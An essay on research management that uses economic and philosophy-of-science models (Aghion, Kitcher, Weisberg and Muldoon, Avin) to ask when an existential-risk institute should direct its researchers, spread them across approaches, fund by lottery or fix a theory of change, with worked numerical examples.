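The chance *a* cancels out because, when a researcher would usually choose the useful approach anyway, the institute gains little by directing her, but she also asks for little in return for being directed.

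*W* rises as a project nears completion, so direction becomes more attractive. Aghion and colleagues imagine a drug that will be worth $10 billion after ten successful stages. At the last stage, wages hardly matter. At the first, there may be only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the other nine will succeed, so completing it is worth about $10 million. The difference between paying a scientist $100,000 and $200,000 then matters much more. They prove that a free stage should never follow a directed one, even if some stages are much harder than others, because a late stage that will probably fail also lowers the value of every stage before it.

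### Four stages, worked backwards

Suppose a project has four stages and a final value of 20, with *p* = 0.5, *a* = 0.6, basic pay of 0.2 and *z* = 2.5. The premium is then 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, and direction is better whenever *W* is above 5. The calculation starts at stage 4, because the value of completing each stage depends on what the institute will do afterwards.

| Stage | Value once it succeeds (*W*) | Worth under direction (0.5*W* − 1.2) | Worth under freedom (0.3*W* − 0.2) | Better choice |
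|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 8.8 | 5.8 | Direction |
| 3 | 8.8 | 3.2 | 2.44 | Direction |
| 2 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.76 | Freedom |
| 1 | 0.76 | −0.82 | 0.03 | Freedom |

The project is barely worth starting, and only if the institute changes its policy halfway. With freedom throughout, it would be worth −0.12, because researchers would too often take the other approach near the end. With direction throughout, it would have the best chance of being finished, 6.25% compared with 2.25% if the policy changes halfway, but it would be worth −1 because the premiums would cost too much.

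Directing research early can even reduce the chance of success if it makes an employer hire fewer people. Aghion and colleagues give an example of a project with eight stages, where several scientists can work independently on each stage. The best policy lets scientists choose their own work for the first three stages, which gives the project a 7.8% chance of success. If a company takes over after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4%, because the company has to pay scientists a premium and so hires only about two for the second stage. The example exaggerates the effect by assuming that scientists who choose their own work cost nothing.

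### How large the premium is

In the four-stage example, a directed researcher costs six times as much as a free one. Stern's study of biologists found a far smaller gap, roughly 20% to 30% of salary by Aghion and colleagues' account. If the premium for direction were 25% of basic pay, directing all four stages would be the best policy, and the project would be worth 0.78. The example's case for early freedom therefore depends on a very large pay premium for directed researchers.

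Aghion and colleagues give reasons to think pay gaps understate this price. Stern could observe only people willing to consider both kinds of job, and some scientists may refuse to work under direction at any salary. Companies also have to pay supervisors. In a field with a few dozen researchers, one refusal could hurt an institute more than paying many premiums would.

They also drop the assumption that the other approach is worthless. A researcher who ignores the next step may discover a new line of research, so direction is better only if its benefits outweigh both the loss of those discoveries and the premium. With a premium of 25%, freedom is better at stage 1 if each detour opens up new work worth more than about 0.9 on average. That is slightly more than the whole original project was worth at the start, so the detours would have to be quite productive. A director could assign someone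 to look for new lines, but would have to guess where to look.

Research on genetically engineered mice loosely fits this account. Aghion et al. (2010), in *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, tracked papers and patents that built on two techniques for switching genes on or off. Companies' patents rose sharply and then fell, while papers, almost all from universities and other public bodies, continued to appear. The model predicts this pattern if free researchers keep starting new lines of research. But universities reward papers and companies want patents, so a similar pattern could appear even if freedom had no effect on what researchers discovered.

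A change in access to one type of mouse provides a cleaner comparison. In the late 1990s, the NIH reached agreements that made these mice cheaper for academics to use. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) found that the change drew in new researchers and led to more varied research. The study shows that researchers who choose their own topics explore more when they have better access to earlier work, but it doesn't compare them with researchers whose topics are chosen for them.

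### When the stakes are enormous

A higher final value makes direction worthwhile at an earlier stage. In the four-stage example, which uses a high premium of 1, an institute should direct every stage if the final value is above about 57, less than three times the original figure. People who work on existential risk often think that success would be worth vastly more than any salary, although Thorstad disputes the largest estimates. If they are right, the model, taken at face value, implies that an institute should direct nearly everything from the first day.

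One objection is that an institute can't pay unlimited premiums just because its mission is important, since each premium uses money that could have hired someone else to work on the same mission. Suppose it can afford 20 free researchers or, with a 25% premium, 16 directed ones. If free researchers take the useful approach 60% of the time, 12 of the 20 will do useful work on average, and direction is better. If they take it 90% of the time, 18 will, and freedom is better. The value of each success doesn't change the comparison.

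This calculation isn't in Aghion and colleagues' paper, and it assumes the institute can find 20 good people with 20 equally valuable projects. If only 16 such people exist, money isn't the constraint, and the stakes matter again.

### A manager who can be wrong

The argument from high stakes also assumes that the manager always knows which approach is useful. This assumption is reasonable for a company testing a nearly finished drug, but doubtful for a director of existential-risk research. The following extension drops it, and this extension too is an addition to the published model.

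Suppose the manager identifies the useful approach with probability *b* and otherwise assigns the useless one. Direction is then worth *bpW* minus the higher pay, so it is better than freedom only when (*b* − *a*)*pW* is greater than the premium. If *b* is no higher than *a*, the left side is zero or negative, so direction is not justified however large the stakes are.

With *a* at 0.6, *p* at 0.5 and a premium of 1, having a manager direct the last stage of a project worth 20 is worthwhile only if the manager is right more than 70% of the time. For a project worth 2,000, the threshold is just over 60%. Higher stakes therefore reduce the margin by which the manager must outperform the researcher, but don't eliminate it. If *b* were only 0.5, directing the last stage of the larger project would lose about 101 in expected value.

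The premium would also change a little, because a mistaken manager sometimes stops a researcher from taking a useful approach that she likes. If she likes the useful approach 60% of the time and the manager picks it 80% of the time, independently of her tastes, she gets an approach she dislikes 44% of the time instead of 40%. That raises the premium from 1 to 1.1, which makes direction slightly less attractive.

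Aghion and colleagues consider an ignorant manager, but one who recognises their own ignorance and leaves the researcher alone. A manager who knows the useful approach half the time, and otherwise stands back, raises the chance that the researcher takes it from 60% to 80%. A manager who is equally well informed but always gives orders lowers it to 50%. Expert reviewers have a weak record of forecasting which grants will succeed, which suggests that directors will often need to stand back.

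In the same version of the model, the manager can work harder to learn which approach is useful. The reward for finding out grows as the project nears completion, so managers gradually take more control. They may still interfere too much early on, because they agree the researcher's pay before deciding how closely to look into her work, so intervening doesn't raise what they pay her. Aghion and colleagues note that Google and 3M apparently let some employees spend a day a week on their own research, but argue that a binding promise of freedom still has value because a manager can withdraw such a privilege.

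For existential-risk research, *b* is probably a better reason than wages to change policy as a project advances. Early on, the questions are obscure to everyone, but the researcher at least knows what she can do. Later, people who have completed similar projects may be familiar with much of the remaining work, so *b* can rise above *a*.

### Keeping control or encouraging initiative

So far, what the researcher and manager know has not depended on who decides. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), both choose how hard to investigate. If the manager can overrule the researcher, the researcher's investigation is wasted whenever the manager also learns enough to choose, so she investigates less. If the manager gives up the right to decide, the researcher works harder to find a good project, but picks the one she likes best.

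The manager has to weigh this extra initiative against the loss of control. The institute loses little by delegating if the researcher's favourite project is nearly as good for it as the manager's choice, but it can lose a lot if the researcher would choose something that helps only her career.

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) tested the model in experiments with 504 people, mostly students in Zurich. In the main game, a manager and a subordinate could each pay for a better chance of seeing what was on 35 hidden cards. The manager's favourite card paid the manager 40 points, and the subordinate had a different favourite. The manager decided who would have the final choice of card. The table shows two versions of the game, which differed only in what the manager earned from the subordinate's favourite card.

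| | Subordinate's favourite pays manager 20 | Subordinate's favourite pays manager 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance that the subordinate finds out, if the manager keeps control | 25% | 35% |
| Predicted chance that the subordinate finds out, if the manager delegates | 55% | 55% |
| Manager's predicted earnings from keeping control | 20.1 | 23.3 |
| Manager's predicted earnings from delegating | 17.3 | 25.6 |
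| How often managers actually delegated | 13.9% | 42.7% |

In the right-hand version, managers should always have delegated if they cared only about points, but they kept control more than half the time. In 92% of those cases, delegating would have earned them more even by their own estimates of how hard the subordinate would work. Practice helped somewhat, but managers still delegated only 56.5% of the time over the last 25 rounds of a 50-round version with an even larger reward for delegating. Managers who delegated and then couldn't stop the subordinate from choosing another card were less likely to delegate again, perhaps because they disliked being overruled.

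Having no control also discouraged subordinates more than the theory predicted. Between 30% and 50% of them, depending on the version, made no effort, although a little effort would nearly always have been worth its small cost. Students choosing cards differ greatly from researchers choosing projects, and researchers who care about a mission may keep working hard without control. Still, the experiment gives some reason to suspect that directors keep more control than is good for their institutes.

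In a study of industrial research projects, *Managing autonomy in industrial Research and Development*, Gambardella, Khashabi and Panico (2020) found that researchers had more autonomy when the resources that made them more productive on a project were scarce or plentiful than when they were in between. Resources are not the same as stages, but if they build up as a project matures, a company might reasonably give researchers freedom early on, direct them more in the middle, and loosen its control again near the end.

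### A new macrostrategy question

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether humanity could recover from the collapse of civilisation, and how the answer should affect an institute's priorities. She doesn't yet know whether to study the fall of past empires, the survival of technical knowledge or the supply of easily mined metals. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Carrick Flynn (2017) used the term "disentanglement research" for work in areas where even the main concepts, questions and methods are poorly defined. He thought AI strategy, then at an early stage, needed a lot of it.

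The director probably can't identify the useful approach either, so *b* may well be below *a*. If it is, the researcher should choose, even if the stakes are enormous. The answer would be different if the director had studied societal collapse for ten years and the researcher had started last month. Even then, it could be worth letting her choose if what she would learn from a bad choice mattered more than the project.

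Aghion and Tirole also expect managers to delegate more when a decision is new to them, since they have little relevant experience that would go unused. A researcher who expects the director to choose between empires and metals has less reason to read widely about both. If she and the director want different things, she may also withhold what she has learned, because a better-informed director would be more likely to overrule her. An institute that directs this kind of work could therefore have less of the information it needs to direct it well.

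However, even a new question can be close to having an effect. In the model, the distance to an effect is the number of successes still needed, and a macrostrategy result might need only one more, which is persuading the institute to change whom it hires next year. *W* could then be high from the beginning. The wage argument for freedom would be weak, but the director's ignorance would still be a good reason to let the researcher choose.

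### A nearly finished policy proposal

Suppose a biosecurity researcher has spent two years on a proposal to make laboratories report accidents with dangerous pathogens. A health ministry will accept comments for another month, and before then someone has to estimate what the rule would cost, put it into legal language and arrange a meeting with officials. The researcher would rather improve her statistical model, though the ministry won't read it.

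Here *W* is high and the useful approach is fairly obvious. Suppose a director who has worked with ministries would identify that approach 95% of the time, while the researcher would choose it 60% of the time. With a 50% chance of success and a final value of 20, direction adds 0.35 × 0.5 × 20 = 3.5, well above a premium of 1. The premium might be much smaller in practice, because she would give up her freedom for only a month.

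The director's experience matters more than their job title. If the director knows nothing about this ministry and the researcher has spoken to its officials every week, the researcher has the real authority. Aghion and Tirole show that managers are more likely to approve a suggestion unchecked when a decision is urgent, since checking takes time. The month's deadline therefore makes finishing the proposal more important, but also makes it harder for an uninformed director to improve it.

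Even routine work can go better when the person doing it decides. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 600 government procurement officers in Pakistan. When authority shifted from the people who monitored purchases to the officers who made them, prices fell by 9% with no reduction in quality. Although buying supplies differs from research, the result is a reason not to assume that a supervisor knows best just because a task is familiar.

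The institute also has to consider how taking over this proposal would affect its next early-stage project. In Aghion and colleagues' model, different scientists can work on each stage, and a project moves from a university to a company once directing the work becomes worthwhile. An institute usually keeps the same researcher on a project throughout, and she may hesitate to start something ambitious if she expects the director to take it over as soon as it looks promising. The institute could give the last month's work to a policy specialist, but the specialist would lack the knowledge she gained over two years.

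Aghion and Tirole suggest that a manager can instead build a reputation for intervening only in important cases. The director could require her to submit this proposal before the deadline and leave the statistical model until afterwards, then keep a promise to let her choose her next project. Colleagues would have to see the director keep that promise several times before they relied on it, which is difficult at an institute where most contracts last two years.

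## Spreading researchers across competing approaches

The best choice for each researcher isn't always the best for the field. If everyone takes the most promising approach, nobody develops the second most promising one, and the field has no alternative ready if the first fails. The field would do better if a few people took an approach they thought less likely to work. For more than thirty years, philosophers of science have modelled how this could happen, with and without someone in charge.

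### Five researchers and two approaches

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) describes a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work, so every chemist uses it. They never find the structure, because only guesswork would have worked.

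In the 1920s and 1930s, apparently rigorous calculations showed that no available force could move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thought geology was better off for their persistence, even if du Toit's own choice was irrational given the evidence he had.

Suppose five researchers are working on a problem with two rival approaches, of which at most one can work. There is a 60% chance that the favourite can work and a 30% chance that the rival can. If an approach can work, each researcher who spends a year on it has a 50% chance of finding the answer. With *n* people on the favourite and *m* on the rival, the chances of success are 0.6(1 − 0.5^*n*) and 0.3(1 − 0.5^*m*). The two approaches can't both succeed, so the field's total chance of success is the sum of these.

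| On the favourite | On the rival | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 58% |
| 4 | 1 | 71% |
| 3 | 2 | 75% |
| 2 | 3 | 71% |
| 0 | 5 | 29% |

The fifth person on the favourite adds less than 2 percentage points to the chance of success, while the first person on the rival adds 15. For curves of this shape, Kitcher showed that the best number of people to put on the favourite is *N*/2 + ln(*p*₁/*p*₂)/(2*k*), where *N* is the number of researchers, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances that the favourite and the rival can work, and *k* measures how quickly extra people raise an approach's chance of success. In the example *k* is ln 2, and the formula gives exactly three. It also implies that a lone researcher should take the favourite, two would do equally well together on the favourite or apart, and three or more should split up.

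Splitting researchers between approaches requires little foresight. A planner who mistook the weaker approach for the stronger one, and so put three people on it, would still give the field a 71% chance of success, compared with 29% if the planner put everyone on it. Grant reviewers predict results poorly, and a planner who predicts no better has much more to lose by concentrating people than by spreading them.

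The size of the gain depends on the approaches being rivals, meaning that at most one can succeed. Kitcher assumed this to simplify the algebra and expected similar conclusions without it. If the two chances are independent instead, so that both approaches might succeed, a split of three and two gives 63%. This is still better than 58%, but the advantage falls from 17 points to 5. Many projects at an existential-risk institute aren't rivals in this sense. Research on volcanoes and engineered pandemics addresses different dangers, and the choice between them depends more on marginal value.

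### Competition for credit

Whether anyone volunteers for the rival approach depends on what the researchers want.

If every researcher wants to use the approach most likely to work, they will all choose the same one, and the field's chance of success stays at 58%.

Researchers who want a prize behave differently. Kitcher assumed that everyone on the successful approach has an equal chance of winning it. If all five researchers work on the favourite, each has about a 12% chance. Moving alone to the rival raises that to 15%, so one of them moves. A second researcher who followed would cut her own chance from 14% to 11%, so the other four stay. This split gives the field a 71% chance of success, although nobody planned it or was trying to help the field.

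Researchers who care only about whether the field succeeds do better still. The first switches approach because that raises the field's chance of success from 58% to 71%, the second because it raises the chance to 75%, and then no one else switches. Kitcher regarded this motive as an altruistic ideal, rather different from what philosophers usually mean by rationality. Many people at existential-risk institutes try to rank their options by external impact, which is close to this ideal, so they might reach the best split without a director.

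But the researchers would need to know what the others were doing and move one at a time. If all five noticed on the same day that nobody was working on the rival approach and switched to it, the field's chance would fall to 29%. They could avoid this more crudely by each independently choosing the rival with a probability of 40%, which would give the field an average chance of 70%. A planner with perfect information would therefore gain only about 5 percentage points over researchers who chose at random in roughly the right proportions.

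Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, uses incentives of this kind to explain the priority rule, the custom of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens treats any system of scientific rewards as a way to allocate effort between research programmes, and argues that this one suits problems where society gains little from a second success, such as determining a molecule's structure.

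The five-person example shows why scarce credit can spread people out, though it isn't Strevens's model. If everyone on the successful approach received the full prize, a researcher would have a 58% chance of winning it by staying on the favourite and a 15% chance by moving alone, so nobody would move.

Hannah Rubin and Mike Schneider (2021) object that models of the priority rule leave out how scientists actually assign credit to one another, which affects the models' conclusions. In the example, the first person to leave the favourite approach gains only if she expects to keep at least 78% of the credit she earns. A junior researcher who thinks a better-known colleague will get much of that credit may sensibly stay with the favourite.

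Another reason credit is a weak incentive in existential-risk research is that when a project helps prevent a catastrophe, there may be no event to point to and no obvious winner. Researchers can still compete for academic credit, but that will tend to spread them across the approaches that journal editors like.

Competition can also fail when an approach needs several people before it makes progress. Suppose there are 20 researchers, and each approach reaches its full chance of success, 60% for the favourite and 30% for the other, once six people are working on it. With fewer than six, the chance follows an S-shaped curve that Kitcher borrowed from population biology, so the first few people add little. If all 20 work on the favourite, each has a 3% chance of the prize. Anyone who switched alone would have a 2.2% chance, so everyone stays and the field's chance remains at 60%. If the head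 of a six-person laboratory moved the whole group, each member's chance would rise to 5% and the field's to 90%. Kitcher concluded that "a certain amount of local autocracy" could make a field more flexible.

This is a better argument for direction than the five-person case, because here even researchers who want the prize, know the odds and see what everyone else is doing can get stuck on an approach. They could agree to leave it together, but a director can make sure they all do.

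### Followers and mavericks

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates researchers who, unlike those in Kitcher's model, have to find out how promising each approach is. The simulation represents a research topic as a grid of 10,201 squares. Each square is one approach, defined by its question, instruments, methods and background theory, and neighbouring squares are similar approaches. A square's height represents the significance of the approach's results. Most of the grid is a plain of worthless approaches, with two hills.

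Researchers start on the plain and follow one of three rules:

- Controls ignore everyone else and try to walk uphill.
- Followers look at the squares around them and prefer the best one that somebody has already visited.
- Mavericks look at the same squares and prefer one that nobody has visited.

Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, taking 80 rounds on average. Ten controls found both in 95% of runs, but those runs took 6,075 rounds on average. Ten followers never found both. A group of 400 followers explored only 17% of the valuable squares. Adding ten mavericks raised this to 28%, partly because the mavericks' trails led followers to better areas. Weisberg and Muldoon recommended a mixture of many followers and a few mavericks.

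Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, noticed that the controls performed suspiciously badly. Simulated researchers who walked in a straight line, without trying to climb, found both peaks in an average of 1,855 rounds. Those who wandered at random until they reached a hill, and then climbed it, needed 249. The original code had errors in two of the three rules. According to the published description, controls on flat ground walked straight ahead, but the program left them standing still 98% of the time.

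Alexander and colleagues accept that dividing labour has obvious benefits, such as avoiding repetition and using different talents, but they deny that this simulation shows a further benefit from mixing bold and cautious researchers. In more complicated landscapes, they found that learning from others helped only in particular circumstances, which depended on features of the landscape that researchers may be unable to know.

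Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, criticized the model on different grounds, noting that a group made up entirely of mavericks did best by Weisberg and Muldoon's own measures. Weisberg and Muldoon had defended mixing mavericks with followers because mavericks probably cost more, but their model contained no costs. The model's followers also spent much of their time repeating finished work, which earned them nothing and which few real scientists would choose to do.

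Thoma replaced the two types with explorers, who move away from other people's work, and extractors, who do something new but close to the best existing work. She also varied how far researchers could see and move. When they could reach only adjacent squares, groups of only explorers did best for most of the run. After 50 rounds, 40 explorers had found 15% of the total value, while an even mixture had found 8%. Once researchers could see and move at least three squares, mixed groups did best. With a range of ten squares, adding explorers also made progress more reliable. If everyone could see and reach the whole landscape, though, extractors crowded onto the higher hill and neglected the other.

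In Thoma's model, then, a mixture of cautious researchers ("extractors") and bold ones ("explorers") helps only if the extractors can see what the explorers have found. Existential-risk institutes keep some of their work private, which limits what extractors can see. In mixed groups with a range of ten squares, extractors each found more than four times as much value as explorers did. An institute that judged people by individual results would therefore get rid of its explorers, although the group needed them.

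In Kevin Zollman's 2010 model, researchers test rival medical treatments, share their results, and come to favour whichever looks better. If everyone sees an early run of misleading results, they may all abandon the better treatment before anyone has tested it properly. As Thoma summarises it, researchers need some diversity in treatment for a time so that they eventually agree on the right one. One way to keep that diversity is to limit how much researchers hear from one another.

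Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that the benefit of fewer connections disappears under other settings of the model, so it is a poor reason to keep institutes apart. Keeping them apart would also be odd advice for a field whose researchers already struggle to share their work. An institute can preserve a minority approach more directly by continuing to pay someone to pursue it.

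### Avin's model of a central funder

Researchers in these simulations go wherever they like, but real ones often need someone to pay for the journey. Shahar Avin, in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (2019), added a funder. Avin worked at CSER, though the model concerns science in general. It runs as follows:

1. The program creates a landscape with many hills, about one for every 100 squares, and places one researcher at random for every 200 squares.
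2. Each researcher completes a project lasting between two and seven years, and the field gains the value of that square. The researcher then looks at the eight squares around it and applies for a grant to work on the best one.
3. Newcomers at random locations apply as well. About one application in five succeeds, and anyone who fails leaves the field.
4. After 50 simulated years, Avin adds up the value of everything the field has found.

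The landscape changes as researchers work, because repeating a finished project has no value. In some runs, a major discovery also lowers the value of similar projects and creates a new hill of valuable projects elsewhere, since breakthroughs make some questions redundant and open up others.

Avin compared five ways of choosing among the applicants:

- *Best* picks the most valuable projects with perfect knowledge. No real funder could do this, so it serves as a benchmark.
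- *Best visible* also picks the most valuable projects, but only among those within two squares of past or current work. This is the stand-in for peer review.
- *Lottery* picks at random.
- *Old boys* renews every existing researcher and admits nobody new.
- *Triage* gives half the grants to the best visible projects and half, by lottery, to projects that reviewers can't see.

Avin based the two-square distance on a study in which reviewers' scores for grant proposals fell steeply once more than about 70% of a proposal's key terms were new to the literature. Moving one square represents a sizeable change in a project. Avin estimated that a proposal three or more squares from earlier work would have almost no chance under peer review.

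On landscapes of at least 100 by 100 squares, the lottery found much more value than peer review. When discoveries could also reshape the landscape, the lottery and triage did about as well as a funder with perfect knowledge. This may be partly because even that funder sees only what a project is worth when it starts, and other people's discoveries can change its value before it ends. Peer review improved when reviewers could see more squares, but triage still did better when they could see four or five.

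A cautious funder might also care about whether each grant produces something and how often grants are renewed. Avin found that peer review made the first more likely, but this advantage was small or absent once discoveries reshaped the landscape. *Old boys* and *best visible* renewed people's grants more often than the other rules did, but led to less discovery.

Although a funder who holds a lottery gives up choosing, any lesson here for an institute is more about admitting people with unfamiliar projects than about leaving its existing staff alone. The established researchers in the model explore very little, because they always apply to do the best project close to their last one. Nearly all the exploration comes from newcomers who start in unexpected places. *Old boys*, the rule that most resembles a permanent staff free to follow its own interests, did badly.

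Avin suggests that explorers matter more when the landscape is larger relative to the number of researchers. In the experiments, though, the number of researchers grew in proportion to the landscape. Larger runs therefore had more researchers and larger totals, and this difference in scale may explain part of the widening gap. An early version of the model gave peer review a slight advantage on small landscapes, which suggests that scale isn't the whole explanation.

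The model leaves out several things that would count against a lottery. Its researchers are all equally skilled, gain nothing from experience, and complete every project they start. It also includes no cranks for reviewers to keep out. Avin does not extend the results to funders who choose people instead of projects, and warns against basing policy directly on a single idealised model.

Sakamoto (2023), in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*, challenged two other assumptions. One is that scientists leave the field after one failed application, which real scientists don't do. The other is that newcomers arrive at random, when existing research groups have usually trained them. Both assumptions favour the lottery, which brings in many newcomers. Sakamoto's version removes researchers only after a period without research, and varies how open the field is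 to people from other disciplines. It also includes baseline funding, a small guaranteed sum for everyone.

In many situations, peer review combined with baseline funding did better than peer review combined with a lottery. Like a lottery, baseline funding supports projects that reviewers would reject, but it also lets researchers keep working on them. The best balance between competitive and guaranteed funding depended heavily on how open the field was. For an existential-risk institute, the nearest equivalent to baseline funding is unrestricted money that pays salaries no matter what researchers work on.

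A few funders have tried lotteries. *Mavericks and Lotteries* (Avin, 2018) describes three schemes for unusual ideas that select partly by lottery: the Explorer Grants of New Zealand's Health Research Council, which began in 2013; the Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!" programme; and Seed Projects, also in New Zealand. All three are closer to triage than to a pure lottery because they operate alongside ordinary grants.

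### A field with few funders

Existential-risk research has few institutes and few large funders, so an approach that one funder overlooks can end up neglected by the whole field. Suppose an unfamiliar approach has a 30% chance of appealing to any given funder. If four funders judge independently, the chance that at least one will support it is 76%. If all four rely on the same advisers and always agree, the chance is 30%. The average number of grants is the same in both cases, but in the second the approach gets either four grants or none.

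Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp of CSER argued in their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk* that a single school of thought, which they called the techno-utopian approach, dominated the field. They objected that it rested on an unrepresentative moral outlook and neglected established methods of assessing risk. They wanted a more diverse field and more democratic ways of deciding what to do about its findings.

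Some funders replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that they wanted to pay for work critical of effective altruism, the movement that supplies much of the field's funding. Cremer responded with *EA Structural Reforms*, a list of proposals on which Kemp had commented. She wanted each effective altruist institution to halve its reliance on the movement's funders within five years, so that it would have to convince outsiders that its work was good and relevant. She also wanted funding decisions to become collective over the same period, after trials with small sums. These decisions would involve public deliberation and a vote, with suitable weight for experts.

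Cremer was less sure about a second group of ideas, which she thought deserved further study. One was to stop institute directors from making strategic, funding and hiring decisions. Another was to set up a separate foundation to pay for research that challenges the movement's institutions.

The funders' reply answers only part of the criticism. Even if a foundation sincerely wants criticism, a researcher whose next contract depends on that foundation has to guess how much it will tolerate. An independent foundation would address this problem more directly than an invitation to criticise the existing ones.

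Some of the proposed remedies could narrow the field in other ways. An institute that needs half its money from outside the movement will probably apply to research councils, whose reviewers have their own bias against unfamiliar work. An effective altruist funder might readily consider research on human extinction that a medical or economic funder would overlook. Having two kinds of funder that overlook different work would still be better than having one, provided that each can support a project alone. If projects need approval from both, the field will be narrower than with one.

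Collective decisions don't guarantee variety either. In the five-person example, everyone agrees that the favourite is more promising, so a majority vote would give it all the money. To support the rival, a collective would have to divide its funds in proportion to each approach's chances, or give each voter a share to allocate separately. Even then, voters who all wanted to fund the likeliest success might give every share to the favourite. A single large funder can deliberately choose a split of three and two, and is well placed to see that nobody is working on the rival. Concentrated funding is dangerous mainly because the field depends so heavily on that funder noticing such gaps and wanting to fill them.

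Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, set questions for researchers in early 2025 when it invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety research. It had about $40 million available and marked some areas as priorities. A list of 21 areas spreads researchers more widely than a single favoured area would, and it may help several people to enter a neglected area at once, which Kitcher's prize-seekers couldn't manage alone. But researchers can also see from the list which ideas the funder already recognises, so someone whose idea falls outside it has a reason to drop the idea or to describe it as part of a listed area.

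One researcher welcomed the list but regretted that so little of it dealt directly with making AI systems do what their developers intend. Another replied that AI companies would probably adopt such techniques anyway if they proved useful, so a charity's money might add little. They disagreed about how much additional funding for this work would achieve, which a funder can't settle by counting the areas on its list.

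### Funding people instead of projects

A funder can avoid choosing research questions by giving money to a researcher and letting her decide how to spend it. Advocates argue that a few people produce most of the value, that an individual is easier to assess than an organisation, and that she can abandon a poor project or collaborator without asking permission.

The five-person example shows the last advantage. Suppose a year of one researcher's time counts the same in the first year as in the second.

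| Arrangement | Chance of success after one year | Chance after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a two-year grant for the favourite | 58% | 60% |
| Everyone starts on the favourite and moves to the rival if it fails | 58% | 87% |
| Three on the favourite and two on the rival throughout | 75% | 87% |

After five people have tried the favourite approach for a year and failed, the chance that it can work falls from 60% to about 4%, and the rival's rises from 30% to 72%. Researchers with personal funding could switch immediately, and by the end of the second year they would have caught up with a group that had split from the start.

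The group that split is still ahead for the first year, which matters if the danger might arrive before the second year. The comparison also makes switching look too easy. Personal funding lets researchers change topic but doesn't make them want to, and they may be slow to accept that a year's effort has failed. Those who do switch tend to do less successful work at first.

A funder who supports people rather than projects may choose five through the same networks and end up with five who prefer the same approach. If they have complete freedom, they will all work on it. Most researchers also work with others, often inside an organisation, so a grant to a person differs from a grant to her team only if she can take the money elsewhere or use it for something new. Funding people seems most useful early on, before a project is definite enough for anyone to assess.

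### Free choice or a planner

These models give a reason for someone to track the whole field, because neither a researcher nor a director can tell from one institute's staff whether an approach is neglected. If three people elsewhere are already working on the favourite, an institute with two researchers should put both on the rival, even though this leaves the institute itself without variety. None of the models compares an institute that assigns projects with one that doesn't.

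Letting researchers choose their own approaches can spread them well enough if each can make progress alone, knows roughly what others are doing, and either cares about the field's success or can win credit by being different. It works badly when a competing approach needs several people at once, or when established researchers keep taking the next small step from their last project. A planner can help in those cases, but ranking all the proposals and funding those at the top is likely to crowd researchers into the same approaches again. In the models, a planner does better by deliberately leaving room for approaches that rank second or that nobody can yet rank.

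That planner seldom needs to assign anyone a project. Suppose two of the five researchers believe the rival approach is more promising. If all five choose freely, three take the favourite and two the rival, which is the best split. Nobody has to be paid extra to do work they dislike, and the two who chose the rival will probably persist longer than colleagues assigned to it would. A director could get the same result by hiring two people who disagree with the other three, and protecting their posts when the majority thinks they are wasting their time.

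## Whether an institute should fix its path to impact

An institute can let researchers choose their own questions and still decide how the answers should reach people. A director who protects two researchers with an unpopular approach, for example, still has to think about what will happen to their results. Institutes usually plan this with a theory of change, which sets out the steps from the work to a better outcome. According to *Theories of change*, an online guide, the literature has no shared definition of the term. The guide recommends always stating the main assumptions behind the steps and how confident the writer is in each.

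### A theory of change for a pandemic report

Suppose a researcher is writing a report urging a government to stockpile reusable respirators for the people who keep food, water and electricity running. Her theory of change might look like this. The probabilities are invented, and each is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Main assumption | Chance |
|---|---|---|
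| 1. She works out how many respirators the country needs and what they would cost | Usable data on essential workers exist | 90% |
| 2. The officials in charge of emergency supplies read the report before the next budget | Someone introduces her to them | 60% |
| 3. The officials ask for the money | They have no cheaper plan that they prefer | 40% |
| 4. The finance ministry pays, and keeps paying (most likely to fail) | Ministers will spend money on a threat that may not arrive while they are in office | 20% |
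| 5. The respirators still work when a severe pandemic starts, and reach the workers | Someone maintains the stock and plans its distribution | 50% |

The chance that all five steps succeed is about 2%. Even then, the report makes a difference only if essential services would otherwise have failed and the government would not have bought the respirators anyway.

Doubling the chance of step 4 would double the chance of overall success, while making the research flawless would raise it by only a ninth. But the researcher may have no influence over a finance ministry. If a few meetings with officials raised the chance of step 2 from 60% to 90%, the chance of overall success would rise by half. So the step most likely to fail is not always the best one to work on.

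In the thread *Do research organisations make theory of change diagrams*, Ray Taylor described the theory of change that many researchers hold without noticing. In this theory, a clever person publishes research, civil servants turn it into a policy, wise politicians approve it, and someone funds it and carries it out well. Taylor objected mainly to the length of this chain. He contrasted it with the coal industry's plan to create confusion about climate science, capture Congress and so block carbon taxes. Obstructing a policy has an advantage over enacting one because blocking any one step is enough.

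### Having a theory, writing it down and enforcing it

The respirator researcher could know exactly which officials she wants to reach without drawing up a table. She would then have a theory of change that nobody else could examine. Writing it down lets colleagues disagree with her about step 4. An institute enforces a theory of change when it refuses or redirects work that doesn't fit.

Fixing a path to impact takes a decision away from a researcher only if the institute enforces it. Suppose a researcher finds the finance ministry hostile and would rather persuade electricity companies to buy respirators for their own staff. An institute that had committed its researchers to working through government would have to stop her or make an exception. But if three colleagues have promised officials a joint briefing in May, the institute has a good reason to hold her to the plan.

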